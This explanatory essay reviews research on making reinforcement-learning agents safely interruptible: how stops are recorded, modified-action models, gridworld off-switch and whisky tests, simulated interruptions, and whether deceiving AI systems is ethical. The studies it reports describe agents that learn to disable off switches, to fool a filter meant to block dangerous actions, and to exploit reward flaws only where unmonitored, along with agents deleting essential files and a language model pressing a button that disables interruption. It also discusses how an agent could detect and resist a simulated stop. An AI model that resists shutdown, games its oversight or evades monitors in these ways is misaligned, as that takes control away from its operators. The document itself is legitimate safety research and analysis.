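If the interruption ends the recording, the designers still have to decide how the agent should value its last step. Take the agent from the first section, which earns 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that its future is worth 10. If the record marks the stop as an ending, nothing comes next, and the training target, toward which the learning rule moves its estimate, is

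1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

If the record marks the stop as a cut, the learning rule fills in the agent's own estimate of the value of continuing, and the target is

1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

With a learning rate of 0.1, one ending lowers the estimate from 10 to 9.1, while a cut leaves it at 10. If an operator stops the agent at one step in ten and the record marks every stop as an ending, the estimate V settles where

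V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V,

which is about 5.3. Situations in which stops are common then look worse than they are, and the agent learns to avoid them.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines when each target is correct. Researchers often stop a simulated episode after a fixed number of steps and start another somewhere else, so that the agent sees more of its world. A common mistake is to record these stops as endings. In one test, an agent on a small grid could walk to a goal worth 50 or one worth 20. Each move reduced its total reward by 1, and episodes stopped after three moves. When the stops were marked as endings, the agent learned to head for the closer goal. When they were marked as cuts, it learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, which is the best policy without a time limit. In another test, a simulated one-legged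 robot trained on episodes of only 200 time steps learned to hop for at least a million time steps, or about two hours.

False endings also make old data misleading. Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, but an agent reaches the time limit more or less often as its behaviour changes, so the stored steps may not reflect how often it reaches the limit now. On a larger grid, an agent learned much more slowly when it had a large store of past steps. When Pardo and colleagues treated the time-limit endings as interruptions, the size of the store made almost no difference.

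They write that the method is valid for any early stop that the environment did not cause, which would include a stop by an operator. It is also easy to adopt, and *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as part of practical implementations of PPO, a widely used policy search method.

If the time limit is a real part of the task, recording it as an ending is correct, but the agent needs to know how much time remains. When told the remaining time, the one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, although it then fell. The same approach could teach the warehouse robot not to start a ten-minute delivery one minute before its nightly stop, but it would also give the robot a reason to prevent the stop if it could.

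Of the three methods, a cut is most like resuming from a breakpoint. A resumed program does the same computation it would have done without the pause, and a cut gives the agent's last state the same expected future as if nobody had stopped it. An ending removes that future, and deletion also removes what the agent did before the stop.

A debugger resumes the program itself, but a learning rule can only estimate what would have happened without the interruption. If an operator always stops a robot at the edge of a cliff, the robot never records a fall, so its estimate of the edge's value may stay as high as its estimate for the safe ground nearby.

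### Answers that reach a length limit

Reinforcement learning often cuts a language model's answers short at a length limit, before they give a result. For each question, the model writes several answers, one token at a time, and a program checks the final results. GRPO, a common training method, then makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer scored above the average for that question, and less likely if it scored below.

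By default, an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and any other answer scores −1. Of four answers, two are right, one is wrong, and one reaches the limit just before it would have given the right result. The average score is 0, so training discourages the unfinished answer as strongly as the wrong one.

In one run described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40 per cent of answers initially reached a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Such a model can raise its score just by writing less. Models do adapt to such limits. In *PAEC* (2026), the share of unfinished answers fell quickly from about a tenth to a low level.

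In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead left unfinished answers out of the update, and their model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36 per cent. They later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. This raised the score from 38 to 41 per cent. They added their techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the earlier ones. The two changes also have opposite purposes, since the penalty teaches the model to finish within the limit and leaving answers out keeps it from learning to do so.

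Leaving unfinished answers out of the update is a form of deletion and can cause the bias that Armstrong described. Suppose long reasoning leads to the right result half the time and otherwise goes in circles until it reaches the limit. If training leaves out the unfinished answers, long reasoning seems to succeed every time.

The experiments fit this account. In *VL Norm* (2025), leaving out unfinished answers produced the longest answers of the methods compared, and the gradual penalty produced the shortest. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that leaving out unfinished answers helped when the limit was about 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, helped less at 24,000, and could make the model worse at 32,000. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) suggests a reason: most answers that reach a high limit are unproductive. Leaving them out mainly hides failures. A low limit probably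 also stops many answers that would have been right.

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models that write computer code, leaving out only a random share of the unfinished answers and none that ended in repetition. Training was more stable than when they left out all unfinished answers or none. The bias toward length remained. Answers grew about as fast when they left out 30 per cent as when they left out all of them.

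Estimating the value of continuing an interrupted episode is difficult with GRPO, which saves computation by comparing answers within a group instead of training a separate model to estimate their value. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a method that uses such estimates to learn from answers the model is still writing.

### Resuming an answer with new weights

A training system can also keep an unfinished answer and let the model complete it later, which is useful because tasks differ greatly in length. *MOLT* (2026) describes how one agent may finish in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool. Several training systems from 2026 therefore pause the answers in progress instead of waiting for the slowest one. They update the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and then continue each answer from its last token.

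*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that interrupted answers should resume "as if never stopped". DeepSeek's system can stop an answer after any token. It saves the model's intermediate results for the text so far, and the model reuses them when it continues.

Resuming an interrupted answer after the weights have changed is much like restoring a program's memory and registers from a snapshot but replacing some of its code. The new weights produce the rest of the answer, partly from intermediate results that the old weights computed. Unlike a breakpoint that a program does not notice, the pause can therefore change the next token.

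The training record has to account for this mixture of policy versions. For every token, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) records the version of the policy that produced it and the probability the model gave it at the time. Training then multiplies the token's influence by the ratio of its current probability to the recorded one. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 would make it count ten times as much, and a few such tokens could dominate the update. *Motif 3* (2026) therefore keeps the ratio between 0.2 and 5. DeepSeek's system ignores tokens produced by weights that are too old.

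In the system described in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the model learns from an interrupted answer, including the part written before the interruption, only after finishing it and receiving a final reward. The pause therefore adds no penalty that the model could learn to avoid.

The order in which answers finish can still bias the record. Short answers finish first, so they dominate the early batches, and the model could learn to write too little. To correct this bias, DeepSeek's engineers can discard some of the short answers that arrive early.

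During training, some of DeepSeek's agents deleted essential files and crashed the computer environment they were working in. The engineers record such a crash as a failure. When other work needs the hardware, however, the same system suspends the agent and resumes it later. This agrees with Pardo and colleagues' rule, because the agent's own action caused the crash, while the need for hardware had nothing to do with its task.

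An operator's emergency stop is harder to classify, because the operator decides to stop the agent, but often in response to something the agent did. If the record marks the stop as a cut, the agent does not learn to avoid the operator, but it also does not learn that its action was dangerous. The designers can teach that separately, for example by penalizing the agent for deleting essential files, whether or not anybody intervenes.

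## Learning when a supervisor changes the agent's actions

A stop button is one of several things that can change an agent's action after the agent has chosen it. A speed limiter may slow a robot that chose to accelerate, and a worn motor may turn it left when it chose to go straight. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treat these cases as one problem. They work out which learning rules make an agent ignore these changes and which make it avoid them.

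### The modified-action model

The Markov decision process assumes that the world always receives the action the agent's policy chose. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption by adding one more part to the model, an action-selection function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the world receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. They call π the virtual policy, and they call the behaviour that P_A makes of it the empirical policy.

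Suppose a robot's policy is to turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and a supervisor changes half of the left turns into waiting. The virtual policy is still 0.9 left and 0.1 right, but the empirical policy is 0.45 left, 0.45 waiting and 0.1 right. Without interference, the two policies are the same.

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions fit this model, where P_A is a mixture of the agent's policy and a fixed interruption policy. P_A can also depend on what the policy would do in other states. For example, a supervisor could test the policy in a simulator and block the real robot if the simulated one misbehaves.

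### Three objectives

Reinforcement learning has several definitions of the best policy, which are guaranteed to be equivalent only when the environment receives the actions the agent chose.

Suppose a warehouse robot first chooses between two corridors. In the left one, it can take a shortcut past some workers for a reward of 3 or go around them for 2. Nine times out of ten, a supervisor replaces the shortcut with a stop, which earns 0. Nobody supervises the right corridor, where the only job earns 1. Each run ends after the job, and rewards are not discounted.

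One objective is simply to maximise total reward, whatever happens to the actions along the way. Evolution strategies pursue it directly. They try many slightly different policies, measure the total reward of each and move toward the better ones, without looking at individual steps. In the left corridor, a policy that chooses the shortcut earns an average of

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3,

and one that goes around earns 2. The best policy therefore goes left and then around the workers, as the supervisor wants. Such direct search is fairly rare in practice because it needs far more data.

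Q-learning pursues Bellman optimality, which requires the Q-values to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q-value in s′,

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as in a world where nobody changes the actions. The shortcut has a Q-value of 3, and so does entering the left corridor. The robot goes left, tries the shortcut and earns 0.3 on average. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning to any kind of change to the actions.

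The third objective, policy value, replaces the highest Q-value in s′ with the Q-value of the next action. After an override, "the next action" could refer to either of two actions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action drawn from the agent's own policy, much like Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt prove that Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed, as plain Sarsa does.

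Empirical Sarsa also gives the shortcut a Q-value of 3, because a Q-value measures what an action earns if the agent carries it out. It would therefore try the shortcut if it were in the left corridor. But it values entering that corridor at 0.3, the average of what follows, and entering the right corridor at 1, so it goes right, away from the supervisor. Its Q-values account for the supervisor's changes to later actions, but not to the action it is choosing now.

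| Objective | Learning rule | Corridor | Choice in the left corridor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Evolution strategies | Left | Go around | 2 |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Left | Shortcut | 0.3 |
| Policy value, virtual | Virtual Sarsa | Left | Shortcut | 0.3 |
| Policy value, empirical | Empirical Sarsa | Right | Shortcut, if it were there | 1 |

An agent that maximises total reward can thus escape interference by moving to places where nobody interferes or by choosing actions that do not trigger it. Choosing such actions can amount to obedience, as in the example, or to deception. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to fool an automatic filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Empirical Sarsa gives an agent an incentive only to move elsewhere, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give it no incentive to do either.

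Like Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, the convergence proofs assume that every action is carried out in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who stopped every attempt at the shortcut would violate this assumption, and Q-learning would never learn that the shortcut's reward is 3. Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, a supervisor steps in only when the policy is certain to choose a particular action. That action has the highest Q-value if the policy is less than certain to choose it, but a low Q-value if the policy is certain to, so no policy always chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

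### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two of the small worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode ends after at most 100 steps.

The off-switch world is the one described earlier, with a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. On the direct route, one cell has a 50 per cent chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there, still losing a point per step, until the episode ends. The direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button 12, according to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. The direct route therefore earns an average of

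0.5 × (50 − 8) + 0.5 × (−100) = −29,

and the route over the button earns 50 − 12 = 38. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone anyway. They score it with a hidden measure that counts only the uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route earns 42. They describe this measure as an imperfect stand-in for safe interruptibility, since it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

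In the whisky world, a flask stands between the agent and a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask. In the modified-action model, a drunk agent is in the same position as an overridden one, because in both cases something else replaces the actions the agent chooses.

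Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid from 6×3 cells to 4×2 to make learning easier. Random drunken steps do less harm on a smaller grid, so they also made most of those steps lead away from the gold. They report the training length as 100 million steps in one place and 10 million in another, and the number of runs per agent as 10 or 15.

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
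|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each agent's final policies all behaved alike, although some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth in the off-switch world during training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused the switching.

No agent did what the designers wanted in both worlds. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold, so it treats drinking as a gain of 5 points with no downside. Q-learning assumes that the agent's chosen actions will happen, which keeps the agent from pressing the button but also from protecting itself against damage.

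The designers can get both behaviours by changing what they record. As an earlier section described, Q-learning learns to avoid interruptions if the data lists the action the agent chose instead of the one that happened. Recording the chosen action is a mistake in the off-switch world, but it helps in the whisky world. If the designers record "right" whenever the drunk agent chose right, Q-learning treats the stumbling as a property of the world and learns to avoid the flask. The designers have to know which changes come from a supervisor and which from damage. The remedy also works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who tests the policy somewhere else first.

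Langlois and Everitt think developers can deliberately use Q-learning's tendency to ignore these changes to make agents easier to control. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of the same model, notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about how people can override it.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference between agents to whether they learn off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa. On this view, only on-policy agents adapt to the interruptions and the stumbling.

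Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to this explanation. It is on-policy, because it learns from actions drawn from its current policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning with both the off switch and the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they behave differently from Virtual Sarsa and sometimes from each other.

The last difference appeared in a third test, in which the agents could do a task in a simulator or in reality. The reward had a flaw that an agent could exploit in both. Before the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulator and aborted the task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Langlois and Everitt trained each agent 100 times for 10 million steps, and each agent learned the same policy every time.

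Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept aborting their real tasks. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulator and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1, although doing the real task properly would have earned 2. Evolution strategies learned to exploit the flaw only where the supervisor was not checking, and behaved well elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four here despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

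They conclude that an agent's response depends on the objective its learning rule satisfies in the long run. A detail in *AI Safety Gridworlds* supports this conclusion. Rainbow, the relative of Q-learning tested there, has an option to learn from the rewards of several actual steps at once. DeepMind's researchers turned it off because with three steps the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those three steps include the stumbling, so the agent no longer assumes that its chosen actions will happen. For the same reason, a developer who turned the option on to speed up learning could unintentionally remove the agent's indifference to interruptions.

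### Policy gradients

These experiments are small and several years old, and they mostly leave out the methods used to train today's language-model agents. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information and write reports, names PPO and GRPO as the main reinforcement-learning algorithms for training them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, as widely used.

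Langlois and Everitt tried one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in a side experiment. Three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tended to execute the actions that the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to exploit this and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the action with reward 1 and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the actions with rewards 1 and 0, and averaged −0.54. It matched none of the other methods, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

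Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, show that an agent trained by policy gradient learns nothing from a step in which the supervisor overrides its action. A policy-gradient update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The probability of each action is a mixture of the supervisor's policy and the agent's, as in Orseau and Armstrong's formula, and during an override only the supervisor's part remains. That part does not depend on the agent's parameters, so the gradient is zero.

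The drawback is that the policy may stay unreliable in states where the supervisor often takes over. A common remedy, which Ma and colleagues mention, is to train the agent to imitate the supervisor's actions on those steps. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extend the modified-action model to a drone that sees only part of its surroundings and relies on a memory of earlier observations. They leave overridden steps out of the policy update in PPO, but the value estimator still learns from the whole flight, including the overrides.

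Leaving the overridden steps out of training does not stop an agent from learning to avoid interruption. In the off-switch world, the agent chooses its own steps until it enters the interruption cell. Even if training ignores the ninety or more steps it then spends standing still, it scores the earlier steps by all the reward that followed. Heading straight for the goal still earns an average of −29, while heading for the button earns 38, so the agent learns to head for the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* found that A2C, which is also a policy-gradient method, did learn this. The paper trained it 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because training was unstable. To prevent this learning, designers would also have to replace the reward lost during the override with an estimate of what the agent would otherwise have earned, as a record does when it marks an interruption as a cut.

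*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes another approach, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues reduce an agent's reward for repeating runs of the same length. In small grids, their agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs while still doing the task well in both. Such agents don't prefer longer runs, so they have one less reason to disable an off switch. But they may still pick the longer run by chance, so choosing at random is not the same as ignoring the switch.

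Some robotics researchers want the opposite and train robots to avoid interventions, on the assumption that a person intervenes when the robot does something wrong. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how this can fail. In one simulation, a supervisor stopped a landing craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method, which rewards the agent only for avoiding such stops, taught the craft to stay away from the ground, because the agent could learn from the stops what to avoid but not that its task was to land. The craft did land when trained with Pronovost and colleagues' method, which also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task.

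### Language models in the same worlds

Two studies from 2026 tested language models in text versions of these grids. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) told the models which actions they could take but not what the goal or the rewards were. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden measure, close to the direct route's score of 42. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect and, when interrupted, concluded that it had picked the object up. A high score on this test can therefore come from a misunderstanding, which a better model or a clearer prompt might remove.

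Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO, but on four other grids. The training raised the visible reward much more than the hidden measure of safety. Because the grids were different, this result doesn't show how models trained with GRPO would respond to the off switch or the whisky.

Gallego did not change the models' weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a description of each grid and its mechanics, with no mention of safety, and planned its whole route in advance. When given a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, it stepped on the button in the uninterrupted episodes, the only ones that counted, and it drank the whisky. The models in Çağatan and Zhao's study mostly avoided the whisky, perhaps because nobody had told them it was worth 5 points and because they could choose each step separately.

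In another condition, Claude reviewed its rewards after every three episodes and rewrote its own instructions. It soon learned to avoid the whisky but kept using the button, the same pattern as Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. When Gallego added a warning after each dangerous step, without saying why the step was dangerous, Claude learned to avoid both the whisky and the button. Somebody had to decide beforehand that pressing the button was wrong and that being interrupted was not, just as somebody had to choose what to record for Q-learning.

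In the instructions it wrote for itself, Claude called the button "a dangerous hazard" and described the interruption cell as safe. Claude did not mention that people may need to stop the agent, so the instructions give the agent no reason to leave a different kind of off switch alone.

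## Moving the interrupted agent into a simulated world

An agent that misses reward when people override it can learn to avoid overrides. In *Enter the Matrix*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose letting the agent keep earning reward in a simulation during the interruption. When somebody presses the stop button, the agent's software keeps running, but its camera images, sounds and position readings now come from a simulator, and its movement commands go to a virtual robot in a copy of the workplace. The real robot halts and accepts remote control, so people can steer it out of danger while the agent continues its task in the simulation.

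The idea comes from adversarial attacks on machine learning, in which an attacker makes a system misclassify an input by altering it in ways a person would not see. Riedl and Harrison feed false input to their own agent so that its data contain no loss of reward.

### Three simpler fixes

An operator could turn off the agent's learning at each press, so that it never records the loss. Riedl and Harrison reply that if the press in effect ends the trial, the trial still earns less. For example, if a robot earns 10 points a step in trials of 1,000 steps and somebody presses the button after step 400, that trial earns 4,000 points. If the robot accidentally knocks the button off the wall in another trial, it earns nearly 10,000 and learns to do so again. This argument depends on the press being marked as an ending in the training record. Marking it as a cut, as Pardo and colleagues recommend,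 would remove most of the difference between the two trials.

Hiding the button from the robot's sensors doesn't help, because the learning rule doesn't need a concept of a button. If the robot pushes a crate against a certain wall, blocking the way to the button, and then receives more reward, the learning rule assigns a higher value to pushing the crate.

The remaining option is to compensate the agent with extra reward for what it loses, as in Armstrong's utility indifference. Riedl and Harrison object that designers would have to add this reward in the right states and in the right amount. If it is too small, the agent still has a reason to disable the button, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off. Their simulator in effect compensates the agent one step at a time, giving each reward in the state that earns it, so nobody has to calculate a total.

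### Returning to the real robot

When the operator releases the robot, the agent's data no longer match the real world. In the simulation the agent is still at work, while the real robot may be at the far end of the building. If the agent has finished learning, the operator can switch its sensors back to the real world, since the agent needs only its current state to choose its next action.

If it is still learning, the jump costs it reward. Suppose the agent earns 10 points a step at its workplace and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that being there is worth 100. The operator has left the real robot five steps away, and each step back costs 1 point. From there, the agent's future is worth

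0.9⁵ × 100 − (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) = 59.05 − 4.10 = 54.95.

The training target for the last simulated step is then 10 + 0.9 × 54.95, or about 59.5, instead of the 100 it would have been without the jump. The agent's estimate for the workplace falls, and the agent again has something to gain by disabling the button.

Riedl and Harrison therefore bring the agent back in two phases. In the first, they copy the agent. The copy controls the real robot with a frozen policy, so it heads back to work without learning. The original stays in the simulation, where it keeps earning reward and updating its Q-values. The second phase begins when the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received in a single step. The system then ends the simulation, transfers the original's Q-values to the agent in the real robot and turns learning back on. In the example,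 both robots are now in a place worth 100, so the switch changes no estimate.

If the simulated robot is in a worse position at that moment, the switch raises the value of its last simulated state. Riedl and Harrison expect this to do no harm as long as moving reduces the agent's reward and the button is far enough away, because the agent would lose more reward by walking to the button than it would gain from the switch.

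The trigger compares single rewards, although the learning rule passes back the value of all future rewards. Suppose a robot earns 10 points per delivery and each delivery takes ten steps. The real robot may have just made a delivery when the simulated robot is one step from its next, and switching then would lose the agent nine steps of progress. Waiting until the two robots' states had equal value would be more exact. A rare reward would cause a bigger problem. If the agent once earned 50 points for an urgent parcel, the real robot might have to wait months for another, and the original agent would stay in the simulation until then.

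### The grid-world test

Riedl and Harrison tried the method on a small grid with one blue cell, representing the place where the agent does its job. The agent earns 10 points for each step there and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walks a fixed route, moving every five steps, and presses the button when passing it. Remote control then moves the agent away from the blue cell in a random direction until the human moves on. The agent can also walk to the button and disable it. In each condition, a Q-learning agent ran for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

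An agent that spends n steps outside the blue cell scores

10 × (1,000 − n) − n = 10,000 − 11n,

which gives the number of steps behind each score.

| Condition | Score | Steps outside the blue cell | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Interruptions begin after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |
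| Interruptions during training, full method | 9,967 | 3 in the agent's data | No |
| The same without the phased return | 9,758 | 22 | No |

An agent trained without interruptions has never lost reward to the button, so it walks back to the blue cell after every press and leaves the button alone. An agent interrupted during training learns by trial and error that it can end the interruptions by taking a two-step detour, which loses it 22 points.

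Q-learning is safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, where the agent's data record forced moves as its own actions. In the grid, however, remote control moves the agent without the agent taking an action, so its data probably record the loss as something that happens in the blue cell, and Q-learning learns to avoid that cell.

With the full method, the agent never disables the button and again scores 9,967, the highest score possible, but this includes reward from the simulation. The real robot spent 263 steps under remote control away from the blue cell or on its way back. With the three steps at the start, it was outside the cell for 266 steps, so its real work scores 7,074. The operators still lose the work the robot would have done during those interruptions, but the agent's data does not include the loss.

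Without the phased return, the agent regains the real robot as soon as the human moves on, and the steps it takes to walk back count against it. Disabling the button would have raised its score by 187 points, from 9,758 to 9,945, but it did not learn to do so in 10,000 trials. It had little incentive to, because the human pressed the button 50 times in each trial and the agent lost only 19 steps beyond the first three, or less than half a step per press.

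Riedl and Harrison then moved the button by one cell and stopped penalizing the agent for steps outside the blue cell. Without the phased return, the agent disabled the button every time and scored 9,970, or 10 points for each of 997 steps, so disabling the button took no longer than walking straight to the blue cell. Once the detour carried no penalty, even a small loss on the way back was enough for the agent to learn to avoid interruptions. With the phased return, the agent did not learn to disable the button in this layout either.

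The grid is an easy case because the agent can earn reward in only one way and is never far from the blue cell. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that a Q-learning agent could not learn to disable the button elsewhere. They also point out that the agent can return to work only if it has already learned enough to find its way back, so the method depends on nobody needing the button too early in training.

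### A false history in place of a pause

Unlike a program paused at a breakpoint, the agent keeps running. Its clock needs no correction, because an hour of remote control is also an hour of simulated work. However, the events it experiences in the simulation do not happen in the real world. If the warehouse robot delivers twelve parcels in the simulation, the real ones are still on the shelf when it returns.

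A Q-learning agent in a grid keeps no record of its deliveries to compare with the shelf. An agent with a memory would notice the discrepancy at once. The operators could deliver the twelve parcels themselves before returning the robot, or edit its memory, but both are more work than resuming from a breakpoint. In the drone experiments of Conrad and colleagues, an overridden agent keeps receiving real observations, so its memory of the flight is accurate even though it was not steering. After a simulated interruption, the agent instead remembers actions it took in a simulated world that has since been switched off.

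The copy that drives the real robot back leaves a gap in this record. If the copy asks a worker to hold a door on the way, the agent that takes over will not remember the request.

The agent can notice the interruption without learning to avoid it, but only if the simulation is as rewarding as reality and the agent loses no reward when it returns. Riedl and Harrison discuss an agent that also learns a model of how one state leads to another. Such an agent would record the jump from its simulated position to its real one, and they expect it to treat the jump as noise if interruptions are rare. A good model might learn to predict the jump, since it always follows a press of the button. Even then, the agent would have no reason to prevent the jump if the states before and after it were equally rewarding.

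### How faithful the simulation has to be

The agent can learn that button presses are bad for it if the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, or learn to get itself interrupted if the task is easier there. The simulation also has to give the agent realistic sensor data. Riedl and Harrison proposed scanning the workplace in three dimensions beforehand and rendering it with a game engine. In 2017 they expected agents would soon be unable to tell such renderings from the real world.

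Their experiment could not test this, because a copy of a grid is exactly like the original. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from the same year, is less optimistic about artificial surroundings in general. It warns that a test environment usually differs noticeably from the place where the agent will work, so a capable agent could learn to behave well only in tests. Its example is diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran.

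People often press the button at dangerous moments, which are the hardest to simulate. Suppose somebody stops a robot that is about to drive into a worker. A faithful simulation continues with the collision, so the agent loses reward for its mistake without anybody getting hurt. It can learn more from this than from a cut in the training record. If the designers instead have the virtual worker step aside, the agent earns reward for driving at people. Simulating the collision requires a simulator that can predict accidents. This problem did not arise in the grid because the agent was always doing its job correctly when the human interrupted it.

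For an agent that reads websites and sends messages, the simulator would also have to invent replies from every site and person the agent contacts. Those replies would have to be consistent with what the agent finds after it returns to the real world.

### What the agent can find out

The method assumes that the agent cannot observe or change the circuits or code that switch its inputs. Riedl and Harrison say they can give no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and modify them. An operator could put the switch on a separate computer, much as a hypervisor keeps its breakpoints where the guest cannot read them.

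That protects the switch, but an agent can also know about the method in general. A language model could have read a description of it. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, the agent can see that the human has pressed the button and that nothing has happened. If the agent knew about the method, this would be strong evidence that it was now in the simulation. A more careful simulator would show the human walking past the button without pressing it.

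How the agent would use this knowledge depends on its goal. If it cares only about the reward it receives, it has no reason to object, since the simulation gives the same reward. If its goal is to have real parcels delivered, the time in the simulation is wasted. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine would also resist the simulation, because virtual paperclips don't count toward its goal. The false history protects the button from such an agent only as long as the agent doesn't suspect that the history is false.

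### From interruption to testing

According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the core of the interruption problem is the difference between the data an agent sees and the data it would have seen without the interruption. The paper lists "continuing the episode in simulation" as one proposed solution, since a simulator can supply the missing data, but does not test it.

Others have used simulation to find faults before anyone needs a button. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz argue that a stop button might not be used until serious harm has occurred. In *The “big red button” is too late*, they propose monitoring an agent continually with simulated ethics tests. Developers of language models now routinely test them in made-up situations, and recent arguments about deceiving AI systems mostly concern such tests. Much of that reasoning also applies to Riedl and Harrison's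 button.

### The objection from deception

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. To find out whether she is safe, the company that made her repeatedly leads her to think she has escaped into the real world. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. Bradley and Saad argue that deceiving her on this scale, mostly not for her benefit, wrongs her. They add that one can accept this without holding that every lie is wrong.

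The argument covers only AI systems that merit moral consideration, meaning those that, on the evidence, have a non-negligible probability of having interests of their own. A table of Q-values for a small grid is a poor candidate. A later robot with a mind like Emma's would be a much stronger candidate, but it would also be more likely to notice a crude simulation, so the deception would have to be more thorough.

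A company might reply that the alternative to deceiving Emma is worse. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often used this excuse for atrocities against outsiders, and that the bar for harming some to benefit others should be very high, though they don't claim it can never be met. The company's reply seems stronger for an emergency stop, where a person may be about to get hurt, but the emergency justifies stopping the robot, which the operator could do openly. The simulation keeps the robot's later training undisturbed, which is a weaker excuse for deceiving it.

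Bradley and Saad also do not think that pleasant experiences would make up for the deception. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that helping a colleague get a pay rise does not entitle you to steal $1,000 from her later. Consent is also a problem, because it should be informed, and Emma cannot be told about a deception that works only if she is unaware of it.

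Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, suggests that developers could avoid this problem by telling AI systems that some of what they see on certain subjects is false, without saying which parts. Finnveden would no longer call the practice deception, and he thinks it would keep most of the safety benefit. In the case of the button, the operators would tell the agent that a press may move it into a simulation, but not when this happens. The agent could then agree to the practice in advance, as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo. Bradley and Saad would still ask whether the agreement counts for much if the developers had trained the agent to give it.

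Telling an agent about the simulation does not weaken the method if the agent cares only about its reward. But an agent that wants real parcels delivered then has a reason to keep people away from the button, which removes the protection. Disclosing the simulation therefore makes the method fail with the agents most likely to resist an ordinary stop.

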